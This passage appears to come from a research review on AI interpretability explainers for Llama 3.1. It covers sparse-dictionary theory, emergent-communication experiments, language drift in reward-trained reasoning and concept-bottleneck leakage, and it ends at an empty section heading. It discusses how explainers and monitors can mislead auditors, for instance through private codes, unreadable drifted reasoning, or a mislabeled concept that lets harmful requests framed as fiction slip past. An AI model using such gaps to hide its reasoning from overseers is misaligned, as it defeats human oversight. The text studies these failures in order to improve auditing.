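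In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a much more encouraging theorem about sparse dictionaries. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a well-behaved dictionary of M. Under a further condition, no other well-behaved dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer active entries, and one with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. They compare this to vocabulary, where somebody who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing alone.

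The two-variable example, where three concepts get by with one active entry instead of two, does not contradict the theorem because it fails the further condition, which Peng and colleagues call richness. Richness requires that when several features are active together, their strengths vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains all the combinations. On/off variables do not meet this condition, since the states "A only", "B only" and "both" lie on just three lines through the origin, and the three-concept code has one concept for each line. If A and B could be active together at any ratio of strengths, such as 0.3 to 1.1, a single direction for "both" could not rebuild all the results. Whether the theorem applies to Llama therefore depends partly on whether the model's variables are on/off or vary continuously in strength, and some may be of each kind.

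Peng and colleagues tested the theory on SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries, trained on two embedding models (networks that turn a whole text into one vector). About 70% of the entries in SAEs with 4,000 entries had counterparts in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their entries. With a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, the overlap was at most 15% and usually zero. Broad entries that vanished as the dictionary grew tended to return when it grew further. These results are evidence against the view that dictionary entries are arbitrary, and they qualify the conclusion that Leask and colleagues drew from smaller SAEs.

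These results apply only partly to a PCD, because the theorem concerns dictionaries that reconstruct the activation, while a PCD's concepts only have to help predict the next words. Even an entry that every training run finds may represent information that the model contains but doesn't use. The limit on active entries also matters. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that an SAE mixes correlated features when it has too few active entries, and mixes features in other ways when it has too many. Huang and colleagues set the number at 16 for every token, but nobody knows how many variables Llama uses at a given token.

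Other positive results depend on similar conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so rare that almost every activation contains only one. In the two-variable example, combining variables that rare barely reduces the number of active concepts. The reduction is 5% when each variable is on for 10% of tokens, but only 0.05% when each is on for 0.1%. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) does not assume that the number of features is known, but it identifies the minimal set that accounts for the data, and a network may well compute with more features than that.

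The code can remain undetermined even when the dictionary is fixed. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the data equally well while activating different entries on some inputs. They regard agreement between independent training runs as a minimum requirement, and researchers can check it without knowing the true variables. If two PCDs trained on the same model divided its states differently, at most one of them could match the model's own variables.

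Ordinary language-model training gives some help too. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) models text as generated by hidden concepts. Under the paper's assumptions, a network that learns to predict the next token has a final representation that is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. This would explain why linear probes work so well when researchers have labels. Without labels, an explainer still has to find the right linear function among many. The theorem also concerns the concepts that generate the text, so by recovering them we would learn what the writer was writing about, but perhaps nothing about the steps Llama takes to choose its next word.

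### Room for the whole text

Sixteen concepts sound like a narrow channel, but their 196 bits per token position leave a lot of room. The figure comes from the number of ways to choose 16 entries from 32,768:

32,768! / (16! × 32,752!) ≈ 2¹⁹⁶

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so identifying one takes about 17 bits. The concepts at a single position could therefore encode 11 tokens. Two of the 16 slots would be enough to encode the current token, because the dictionary contains more than 500 million different pairs of concepts.

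In pretraining, the message covers 16 positions and can carry about 3,100 bits. By then, Llama has read only the fixed chat header and the first two segments of the passage. Those segments total 32 tokens, which can be encoded exactly in at most 543 bits. The bottleneck would have to be nearly six times narrower to prevent the message from containing a complete copy of the text.

This is an upper limit, and the encoder may come nowhere near it. To copy the text, it would have to find the earlier words in the activations of layer 15 using linear scores, and the decoder would have to learn to interpret them. Copying would still help lower the pretraining loss. Llama's prediction depends only on its weights and the text before it, and the decoder has nearly the same weights, so a decoder that recovered the text could predict the next words about as well as Llama does without receiving any intermediate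 results of Llama's computation. The loss could therefore be low even if the message were only a compressed transcript, and a label such as "the token 'Jeff'" would be unsurprising in such a code. Text inversion of this kind is a known problem in activation oracles.

### The transcript as a ceiling

Information theory limits what any explainer can add to the text. Let Y be a fact that the conversation so far settles, such as whether the user has mentioned a trademark. Let T be the transcript, *h* an activation and Z the explanation of it. The mutual information I(Y; Z) measures how many bits of uncertainty about Y reading Z removes. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, the total uncertainty H(Y) is one bit.

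The subject model computes *h* from T, and the verbalizer writes Z from *h* alone. Each step can lose information about Y, but neither can create any. This is the data-processing inequality, and Denamganaï applies it to get

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y)

The transcript contains all the information about Y, so a monitor who has read it gains no further information about Y from the explanation. The same argument applies if Z is a list of concepts. An explainer that correctly reports what the user said shows that this information was preserved, but anyone could have obtained it by reading the conversation.

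Explainers are meant to reveal facts about the model's processing. Denamganaï points out that the value of activations for this purpose depends on what the monitor knows about the weights. A monitor who knew all the weights could compute every activation from the transcript, so looking at the activations would add nothing. Without that knowledge, a monitor can learn from the activations about a disposition that fine-tuning has instilled but that is not yet evident in the text.

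The bound measures information but doesn't account for the effort needed to extract it. In a long multiplication, the digits of the problem determine every carry, but a reader has to work each one out. An explanation that reported a carry would add no information to the transcript, but it could still be useful to a busy reader.

Developers build both halves of an explainer pair from the subject model or train them on its activations, so the pair is not in the position of a monitor who doesn't know the weights. A PCD's decoder could in principle recover the text, rerun the computation in its own layers and report a true fact about Llama's processing that the message never contained. The decoder would then be predicting Llama's processing by running a near-copy of it. The prediction would probably fail if somebody fine-tuned Llama further and left the decoder unchanged, and an auditor looking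 for hidden dispositions is likely to face that situation.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

An explanation can mislead without containing a cipher or a copy of the text. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence in ordinary English can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does, and that reconstruction rewards only the identification. They imagine an explanation that makes two claims: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the second would not lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

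Their other example returns to the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase indicates how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only what the phrases have in common would score them equally. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is an idealisation, since a real activation holds much more than Texas and the two phrases would produce somewhat different vectors.

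The main counterevidence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted single claims from explanations and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which suggests that the objective rewards truth to some extent. But deleting false claims related to the context did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the context, and that true claims help more because they are usually the closest. They add that the rate of invented claims stayed flat during training, although it should have fallen if false claims lowered the score. All the deleted claims concerned the input text, so the experiment does not show how claims about the model's reasoning affect the score.

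An explanation can thus carry much information about which activation produced it, making I(Y; Z) high, and still describe that activation's role falsely. Šekrst and Geld do not establish how often this happens, but their argument shows that a good reconstruction is no evidence against it.

### Competence, understanding and legibility

Huang and colleagues are more optimistic about what training can guarantee. They argue that an assistant which succeeds at a verifiable interpretability task must have learned something true about the model's internal structure, so that "its competence implies understanding". Two of the tasks they consider involve intervening on the model. In one, an agent reads a description of a behaviour and switches off neurons to change it. In the other, an agent transplants part of an activation to transfer an attribute. The claim is plausible for such tasks, because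 an agent that regularly picks the right neurons must know something about which parts of the network produce the behaviour.

Predicting web text is a weaker test. A successful encoder must locate useful information in layer 15, and where that information lies is a fact about Llama's internal structure. But the encoder with the scores a − b, b − a and a + b − 0.5 can succeed fully, although none of its concepts corresponds to A or to B. An encoder that merely relayed the text would also succeed. Success therefore shows that the encoder can find information present in the activations, but not that it identifies what Llama uses or how Llama divides it up. Some of the later tests in the same paper require more of the decoder. When the experimenters add a concept to Llama's activations over the message "Hi.", the text contains no trace of it, so a decoder that names the concept must have got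 it from the activations.

Huang and colleagues also compare PCD training to an assistance game, in which one agent learns to help another, and this description fits the theory better. The encoder helps the decoder, so its concepts become legible to the decoder. If the decoder were a person, they write, the concepts would be legible to people by design. On this view it doesn't matter whether linear directions are the true structure of the network, as long as they give a compressed summary that people can inspect and the decoder can elaborate on.

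The decoder can learn from millions of examples what each combination of columns and scores implies, but a person has only the labels of the rows. In the two-variable example, the passages on which "A without B" scores highest all contain A, so the labelling model would probably output the label "A". The usual simulator test would not reveal the error, because on randomly drawn text a simulator that predicted activity exactly when A is on would reach a correlation of 0.94 with the concept's real activity.

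This does not make the decoder less accurate, because it has a separate concept for "both", but it can seriously mislead a person who relies on the label. If A is "the user wants something harmful" and B is "the text is fiction", an auditor who watches the concept labelled "harmful request" would catch nine cases in ten but miss every harmful request presented as fiction.

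## What languages invented by neural networks turn out to encode

In theory, an explainer pair could learn any of several codes, and training determines which one it learns. For about a decade, researchers have had small neural networks invent languages in games where the researchers know exactly what the messages must convey. This lets them check what a successful message encodes, which is much harder for a model such as Llama.

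### From lanterns to referential games

The basic setup is the Lewis signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). A sender observes some state of the world, a receiver sees only the signal and acts on it, and both get the same payoff. In Lewis's example, a sexton learns whether the British army is coming by land or sea and hangs lanterns in a church tower for Paul Revere to see. One lantern for land and two for sea works, and so does the reverse, as long as both men follow the same rule.

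In a referential game, a speaker network sees a target, such as a photograph of a beaver, and usually some other items, called distractors. It sends a message made of symbols that have no preset meaning. A listener network receives the message, sees the target and distractors in shuffled order, and picks one item. If it picks the target, both networks get a reward, and training makes the choices that led to the reward more likely.

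How much the message must convey depends on the distractors. If the only other picture is of a telephone, a symbol for "brown" would be enough. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) points out that if the candidates include every possible object, the listener has to identify the target completely, which makes the task a reconstruction game. NLA training is close to a reconstruction game.

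In its summary of the field, *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes the codes of such pairs as functional but often not compositional. A language is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. Someone who knows "green" and "circle" can then understand "green circle" without having seen the phrase before. The labels of a PCD rely on a similar assumption, since they give each concept one meaning that stays the same whichever other concepts appear with it.

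### Structure under tight limits

By 2017, several groups had raised hopes for invented languages by reporting that networks developed readable ones without any human examples. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested this with 64 objects, each having one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four line styles. One network, A-Bot, sees the object. The other, Q-Bot, has to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only Q-Bot knows which two. They exchange single symbols over two rounds, and then Q-Bot answers. The networks were trained on 80% of the objects and tested on the rest.

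With 64 symbols each, A-Bot and Q-Bot reached near-perfect reward in training. But A-Bot mostly sent a pair of symbols that stood for the whole object, regardless of the questions. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle. On unseen objects, Q-Bot named both attributes correctly only 25.6% of the time, because training had not established a code for those objects.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, exactly enough for one word per attribute and one per value, but the networks used them differently. Q-Bot's first symbol identified the pair of attributes it needed. A-Bot's two answers together identified one of the 16 possible combinations of values, and the second answer had no meaning of its own.

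A compositional language appeared only when A-Bot had four symbols and no memory of the previous round. Q-Bot then used one symbol to ask for colour and another to ask for shape, and A-Bot's "1" always meant blue in reply to the first and triangle in reply to the second. Accuracy on unseen objects rose to 74.4%. The bots had earned near-perfect rewards in training with all three languages, so those rewards could not be used to tell the languages apart.

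### Measuring structure

Reading a language by hand works for 64 objects but not for thousands, so researchers use numerical scores. The standard score is topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects, researchers compute the distance between the objects and the distance between their messages. The score is the rank correlation between these two lists of distances, and its maximum is 1.

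The four-object language of Kuciński and colleagues has a regular version and a swapped version. In the regular version, the red square is *aa*, the red circle *ba*, the green square *ab* and the green circle *bb*. In the swapped version, the two circles exchange names. The distance between two objects is the number of attributes that differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of single-letter edits that turn one into the other.

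| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edits, regular language | Edits, swapped language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, green square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square, green circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, green square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, green circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green square, green circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the regular language the two distances agree for every pair, so its topographic similarity is 1. In the swapped language the most different objects have names only one letter apart, and its score is −0.5. All 24 ways to assign the four names allow perfect communication, but 8 score 1 and 16 score −0.5, so a random assignment scores 0 on average.

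Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added two stricter scores. Positional disentanglement (posdis) measures whether each position in the message informs the listener about one attribute only. For each position *j*, take the attribute *a₁* about which its symbol *s* carries the most information and the runner-up *a₂*. Then average over positions:

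posdis = average over *j* of [I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j)

Here I is mutual information and H is the total uncertainty about the symbol. In the regular language each letter carries one bit about one attribute and nothing about the other, so posdis is 1. In the swapped language the first letter still gives the shape, but the second letter on its own carries no information about colour or shape, so posdis is 0.5.

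Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) applies the same formula to the number of times each symbol occurs, ignoring order. The regular language scores 0 because the number of *a*'s is equally informative about colour and shape. A language with separate letters for colours and shapes would score 1, regardless of their order.

All three scores depend on which attributes the researcher lists. If the list replaced colour with the odd property that the swapped language's second letter encodes, the swapped language would have a topographic similarity of 1 and the regular one −0.5.

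### Languages that generalise without being compositional

Many researchers had treated success on unseen combinations of attributes as a sign of compositional structure. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this assumption with a reconstruction game whose objects had two to four attributes, each with up to 100 values. The networks trained on 90% of the combinations and were tested on the rest.

Accuracy on unseen combinations depended heavily on the size of the world. It was zero with two attributes of ten values each and almost perfect with 100 values each. Accuracy also depended on the share of its possible combinations in which each value appeared. When Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from increasingly large worlds, that share shrank and accuracy fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then 22.8%. Part of the failure that Kottur and colleagues saw may therefore have come from using a world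 with only 64 objects.

Structure mattered much less. Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether accuracy on unseen combinations correlated with each of the three scores in 141 game settings, and found a significant correlation in only four. In one setting, languages with over 98% accuracy had posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

Two of these languages show how this is possible. In the more orderly one, messages have three symbols. The listener can recover the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the other attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol is nearly useless by itself, but it resolves the cases that the other two leave ambiguous, raising accuracy on either attribute to 100%. In the other language, which has a posdis of 0.05, every symbol carries a little information about both attributes. When any one position was scrambled across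 messages, the listener got both attributes right at most 8% of the time. A person who tried to label this language's symbols one by one would fail, although the listener understood over 99% of its messages, including new ones.

Compositional languages did help new listeners. Chaabouni and colleagues froze the speakers and trained new listeners on their languages. The higher a language's posdis, the faster a new listener of the original design learned it (a correlation of 0.87) and the better that listener handled new combinations (0.80). The original speaker and listener gained nothing from this, so their training did not favour compositional languages.

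Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, objected that the test had been too easy because networks that have seen every value in dozens of combinations can interpolate. They repeated the game with two attributes of 100 values each, but let one value, 0, appear in only three training examples: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hard test used all other pairs containing a 0. The original networks scored 0.00 on average. Networks with an attention mechanism designed to favour systematic rules averaged 0.42, though results varied widely between runs, and their languages were more compositional (posdis 0.71 against 0.32). No run with low posdis or low topographic similarity succeeded on the hard test, but many runs with compositional languages also failed.

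Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of generalisation. But the comparison varies the networks along with their languages, and the original listeners reached only 0.44 on such pairs even when they trained alone on flawless handwritten messages. Some of the failure therefore comes from the listeners rather than the languages. The distinction between the two tests still matters for explainers, because an auditor looks for rare things, such as a hidden objective that affects one conversation in ten thousand, and high average accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence that a code will handle them.

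If tight limits produced structure in Kottur's game, too much capacity might remove it. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) explains the trade-off with a grid of five colours and five shapes. Numbering all 25 objects takes 5 bits per message and requires both networks to store 25 entries. Encoding colour and shape separately takes 6 bits, 3 for each, but requires only 10 entries. A small network with a wide channel should therefore learn separate codes, while a large network could memorise every object. In a world of a million objects, the smallest networks succeeded only when the channel was wide enough for separate codes. But the researchers found no upper limit on capacity above which large networks lost structure, and they call its existence an open question.

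The task can also encourage structure. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) replaced the usual game's single target with a set of objects that share a property, such as being red triangles. In one version the listener sees different examples from those the speaker saw, so a message that picks out individual pictures is useless. The resulting languages were considerably more systematic and easier to interpret than those from the usual game. An explainer normally has to describe a single activation, which is closer to the single target than to the set.

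### Symbols that work on noise

The experiments so far test how messages divide up agreed attributes. With photographs, it is also unclear whether the symbols refer to the objects at all. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated a well-known referential game with photographs of 463 kinds of thing. A pretrained vision network turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers. The speaker saw a target and one distractor, always of different kinds, and sent one of 100 symbols. In one version, the listener saw the same two photographs, and in the other it saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing.

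They then tested the trained pairs on random noise. Each "image" was a list of random numbers, so it contained no objects to refer to. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Training | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs | Test: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Success on noise means that the speaker and listener could tell two inputs apart without relying on what the inputs depict. When Bouchacourt and Baroni kept the same two noise inputs but switched which one was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases. This suggests that the symbols encode a comparison between the two inputs, perhaps that the target has more of some low-level quantity.

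The networks' internal representations support this reading. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each pair of images was in the speaker's representations, in the listener's and in the original input, then correlated the three sets of similarities. In successful runs of the first game, the speaker's similarities correlated almost perfectly with the listener's (0.98), but both correlated only loosely with the input's (0.33). For example, the similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the speaker, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

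Despite the noise test, the networks may still have used some of the content of the photographs. In the second game, the speaker and listener saw different beavers and still succeeded 83% of the time, which requires using something the beavers have in common. But only 19 of 100 training runs of that game succeeded, compared with 96 for the first game. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that when such experiments use fixed, pretrained features, they can examine how a language relates to its input, but not how language and perception shape each other.

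More recent networks do produce symbols with recognisable associations. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained groups of networks on photographs of celebrities and compared their symbols with human annotations that the networks never saw. One symbol tended to accompany faces labelled smiling, young and blond, and another tended to accompany faces labelled male, grey-haired and not young. Each symbol covered several correlated attributes, much as a PCD concept might cover "A without B". These associations could still arise from a low-level cue such as brightness, which the noise test would help to rule out.

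### Fixed roles and private languages

In the main experiments by Toquebiau and colleagues, every network alternates between speaking and listening, and after each round the listener also learns to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. The researchers compared these groups with groups in which half the networks only speak and half only listen. They measured whether a group shares a language by computing the probability that two speakers use the same symbol for the same scene.

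On a set of everyday photographs, the groups with fixed roles succeeded in 97.9% of games, but two speakers agreed on a symbol only 1.6% of the time. The listeners had learned a separate language for each speaker. With alternating roles and imitation, success was 99.6% and agreement was 94.1%. On the celebrity photographs, adding imitation to the alternating groups raised agreement from 68% to 83% and lowered success from 98.6% to 97.4%. Newcomers also learned the more widely shared languages in about half as many games.

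In an explainer pair, the encoder always writes the messages, the decoder always interprets them, and no third network takes part. In these games, networks arranged this way were highly successful without any pressure to develop a language that others could use.

### How English messages drift

An NLA's warm start teaches it English, so it does not start from meaningless symbols. The closest experiments begin with networks that already write English and then reward them only for completing a task. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) linked two small translation networks, one from French to English and one from English to German. The first received a reward when the second produced the right German, regardless of the English in between. The paper scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

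| Training | BLEU of the English message | BLEU of the final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German half learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without a constraint, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. For "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table", the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" repeated several more times. The second network correctly translated this as a sentence about an old man. In one run, "punk" had come to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 messages whose reference contained "child", although no training data linked the two words.

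About three quarters of the gain in German came from adapting the second network alone, which left the English untouched. The small extra gain from adapting the first network too did not justify the drift it caused in the English. The constraints even improved the German, presumably because they kept the first network from exploring useless messages.

The fluency reward came from a language model trained on ordinary English, so it doesn't penalize fluent sentences about the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues give the example of an intended message about two elephants and a lion, where "democracy is a political system" would still score well on fluency. The second constraint therefore rewards messages from which a separate network can find the matching picture. With both constraints, the messages were slightly less typical of English but much closer to the intended meaning.

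### Fluent, true and still private

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, asked how well people understand such messages. Their speaker describes one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a listener has to pick the right one. The paper distinguishes three ways the messages can drift from natural language. In structural drift, they stop being grammatical ("it is camping camping"). In semantic drift, they stop being true of the picture, as when "tree" comes to mean the ground. In pragmatic drift, the trained listener interprets a message differently from how a person would.

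They compared several ways of combining English with reward. The percentages below are for the harder pairs of scenes, where guessing scores 50%. Each figure for people comes from 400 judgements, so differences of two or three points mean little.

| How the speaker learns | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions first, then reward | 82% | 62% |
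| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together, captions weighted low | 94% | 71% |
| Captions and reward together, equal weight | 90% | 69% |
| Frozen caption writer; reward trains a choice among 20 captions | 92% | 81% |
| The same, but choosing by a model of the listener | 83% | 86% |

The language that worked best with the trained listener was useless to people. Adding reward to a caption writer always raised the listener's score, but people did worse than with plain captions whenever the reward could change the caption writer. A KL penalty recovered only about half of this loss. The last two methods keep the caption writer fixed. In the last, the speaker estimates which scene a listener would pick for each candidate caption, then combines this with the caption's probability for the target scene. Of the trained methods that use generated captions, only this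 one significantly beat plain captions with people, and it lost much of the advantage with the trained listener.

Lazaridou and colleagues then ruled out structural and semantic drift. The speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. As the researchers let reward change more parts of the two networks, the trained listener's score rose from 88% to 96%, but human listeners' score fell from 92% to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the trained listener picked correctly. The message had evidently gained an additional meaning for the two networks, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

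This is the most worrying of these results for explainers, because checking each statement in a message against the facts would not reveal the problem. But the effect was only a few points, and it appeared with small networks in a narrow task.

### Keeping the meaning while learning the task

Linguists have studied drift in human languages since the early twentieth century, as *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) recounts in its review, and one remedy for machines comes from their research on how languages pass between generations. A learner who hears only a limited sample of a language tends to keep its regular parts and lose the rest. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, turned this into a training loop:

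1. Copy the current speaker and listener, the students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a while, which lets their language drift a little.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many examples, and train the student speaker briefly to imitate them.
4. Train the student listener to understand the student speaker, and start again.

The imitation phase is kept short so that the student speaker picks up habits that recur across many messages but not the one-off conventions of a particular pair. Lu and colleagues tested the method in a game with 3,125 objects and a predefined word for each of 25 attribute values. The networks began with about 65% accuracy on both the words and the task. Ordinary training on reward improved both scores, but it improved task accuracy more than word accuracy, which means that some words had taken on private meanings. Seeded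 iterated learning scored higher than ordinary training on both.

The main alternative, supervised self-play, continues training on human examples while the networks learn the task. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), the same group reported that supervised self-play can collapse late in training and that their own method makes human text less probable under the model. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems. All of these methods only preserve whatever language the networks start with, so none requires the final language to make sense to a person.

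Drift has since become a practical concern for large language models, whose written reasoning can become strange when training rewards only the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such training allows the reasoning text to move arbitrarily far from human language, whereas training on fixed examples limits the distance. They also prove that limiting drift limits the achievable reward. However, their measure of drift includes the distribution of final answers, so a model that becomes almost certain of its answers counts as drifting without limit even if its reasoning stays in plain English.

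Their experiments test more directly whether others can read the text. They trained three small models to solve school maths problems, either on worked solutions or by rewarding correct answers. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the problem, and guessed which answer would follow. For Llama and Gemma, which had to learn new skills to earn the reward, reasoning from the reward-trained versions was harder to follow. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was hardly any difference. The reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at reading each other's reasoning than the runs trained on worked solutions, which suggests that each run's reasoning had changed in a different way.

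### Training for an unfamiliar partner

Private conventions arise because both networks adapt to each other, so one way to prevent them is to freeze one network. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on informative human captions, froze it and used it to reward new speakers. People then understood the speaker with the KL penalty 75% of the time, up from 69%, and the one that chose among 20 captions 86% of the time, up from 81%. The other two speakers barely changed. A speaker can still learn to exploit a frozen listener's quirks, but the two networks cannot develop new meanings together.

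*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method that changes how a network interprets its partner. The paper tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Networks that train together invent conventions, such as using a hint about red cards to mean "discard your oldest card". A partner who didn't train with them and takes the hint literally will play badly.

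In off-belief learning, a network chooses its moves as if all earlier moves came from a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and future moves would come from the policy it is now learning. A random player's hint about red cards tells other players only that those cards are red, which must be true under the rules. The network therefore learns to use only the literal content of hints. Repeating the procedure with the learned policy as the new fixed policy adds conventions one step at a time. Each step has a single solution, so networks trained separately learn compatible conventions.

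The method needs messages that already have some meaning. In a referential game with arbitrary symbols, a random speaker's symbol has no meaning, so the networks would never begin to communicate. A PCD's concepts also have no meaning before training. An English explainer could in principle use a plain describer of activations as the fixed policy, but somebody would first have to build one whose descriptions are true.

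### What carries over to explainer pairs

The drift experiments are the closest parallel to NLAs. Both start from fluent English and then reward the text only for its effect on a partner that keeps learning. An NLA's KL penalty keeps each explanation close to what the verbalizer would have written for the same activation after the warm start. It therefore constrains meaning as well as fluency, unlike the language-model reward used by Lee and colleagues. The KL penalty in Lazaridou's game also compared the speaker with an earlier version of itself, but people still understood the result less well than plain captions. If Sullivan and Koller are right that drift accompanies learning new skills, NLAs are at risk of drift, because reinforcement learning roughly doubles their FVE.

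Scale may reduce this risk. The translation networks of Lee and colleagues had 256 hidden units, and a large language model has far stronger learned associations between words and meanings. *From Signals to Structure* describes a 2025 experiment in which language models played a referential game over several generations, and languages that began with one signal per object gradually acquired compositional structure. Those models and the ones in the paper's own experiments had frozen weights and adapted only through their prompts. Training changes the weights of both halves of an NLA, so the comparison is imperfect.

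PCDs also differ from the game-playing networks in their task and architecture. The speaker in Bouchacourt and Baroni's game could succeed by comparing two inputs, but a PCD's encoder receives no distractor and has to help predict 16 tokens of varied text. Merely telling two activations apart would help little with that prediction. The encoder is linear up to the selection of the top 16 concepts, so activations that are close together will mostly activate the same concepts. It therefore cannot implement a codebook like A-Bot's, in which similar objects may have unrelated names.

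The decoder has no such restriction, so it can interpret a concept differently depending on the other 15, just as the listener in Chaabouni's orderly language used the first symbol to resolve the other two. The limits that produced structure in Kottur's game do not apply either, since a PCD's dictionary is large and its decoder has eight billion parameters. The variety of web text should help a PCD handle new combinations, but Chaabouni and colleagues found that networks can handle new combinations with codes that nobody can read symbol by symbol.

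Researchers could establish this about the games because they had built the worlds and knew every object's attributes. To check an explainer in the same way, they need a subject model whose variables they already know.

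## Tests in which the true variables are known

Researchers can know the true variables by choosing them. In a concept bottleneck model, they label every training example with a list of concepts, and the network has to predict those concepts before it predicts anything else. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network scores an image for concepts such as "bone spurs", and another, the label predictor, estimates the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. The layout resembles a PCD's, but researchers define each concept before training starts, so they can check whether its score reflects that meaning and nothing else.

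### Information that leaks through the scores

The scores often carry more information than the true labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on images of handwritten digits to output the probability that a digit is a 4 and the probability that it is a 5. The images included no 4s or 5s, so the true labels were always "no". A label predictor then used the two probabilities to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It reached 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from the true labels, which would have been no better than guessing.

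The scoring network had trained without any reference to odd and even numbers, so nothing had pushed it to pass this information on. It did so because the probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". Two images might get probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001. Both mean "not a 4", but the difference depends on the shape of the digit, and the label predictor can learn to use it. Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

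I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is the information that the scores ĉ add about the answer *y* for somebody who already has the yes-or-no labels *c*.

Leakage gets worse when the two networks train together. Mahinpei and colleagues set up a task with three independent quantities, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive, but gave the bottleneck concepts for only two of them. When those two disagree, the missing one decides the answer, so the best possible AUC from the two concepts' true labels is 0.875. The trained model reached 0.999. Each concept's score alone predicted the sign of the missing quantity with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled slot did not solve the leakage, because the slot didn't reliably encode the missing quantity.

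A PCD also trains its two halves together and passes on scores that its written labels leave out, so it can leak in the same way. Rounding the scores to yes or no might not stop this, because a large set of yes-or-no concepts can also describe an input in detail. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that, with high probability, even random concept directions preserve the separation between classes once their number is on the order of the number of dimensions. A PCD has eight times as many directions as dimensions, although only 16 reach the decoder at each token.

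### What it costs to stop the leak

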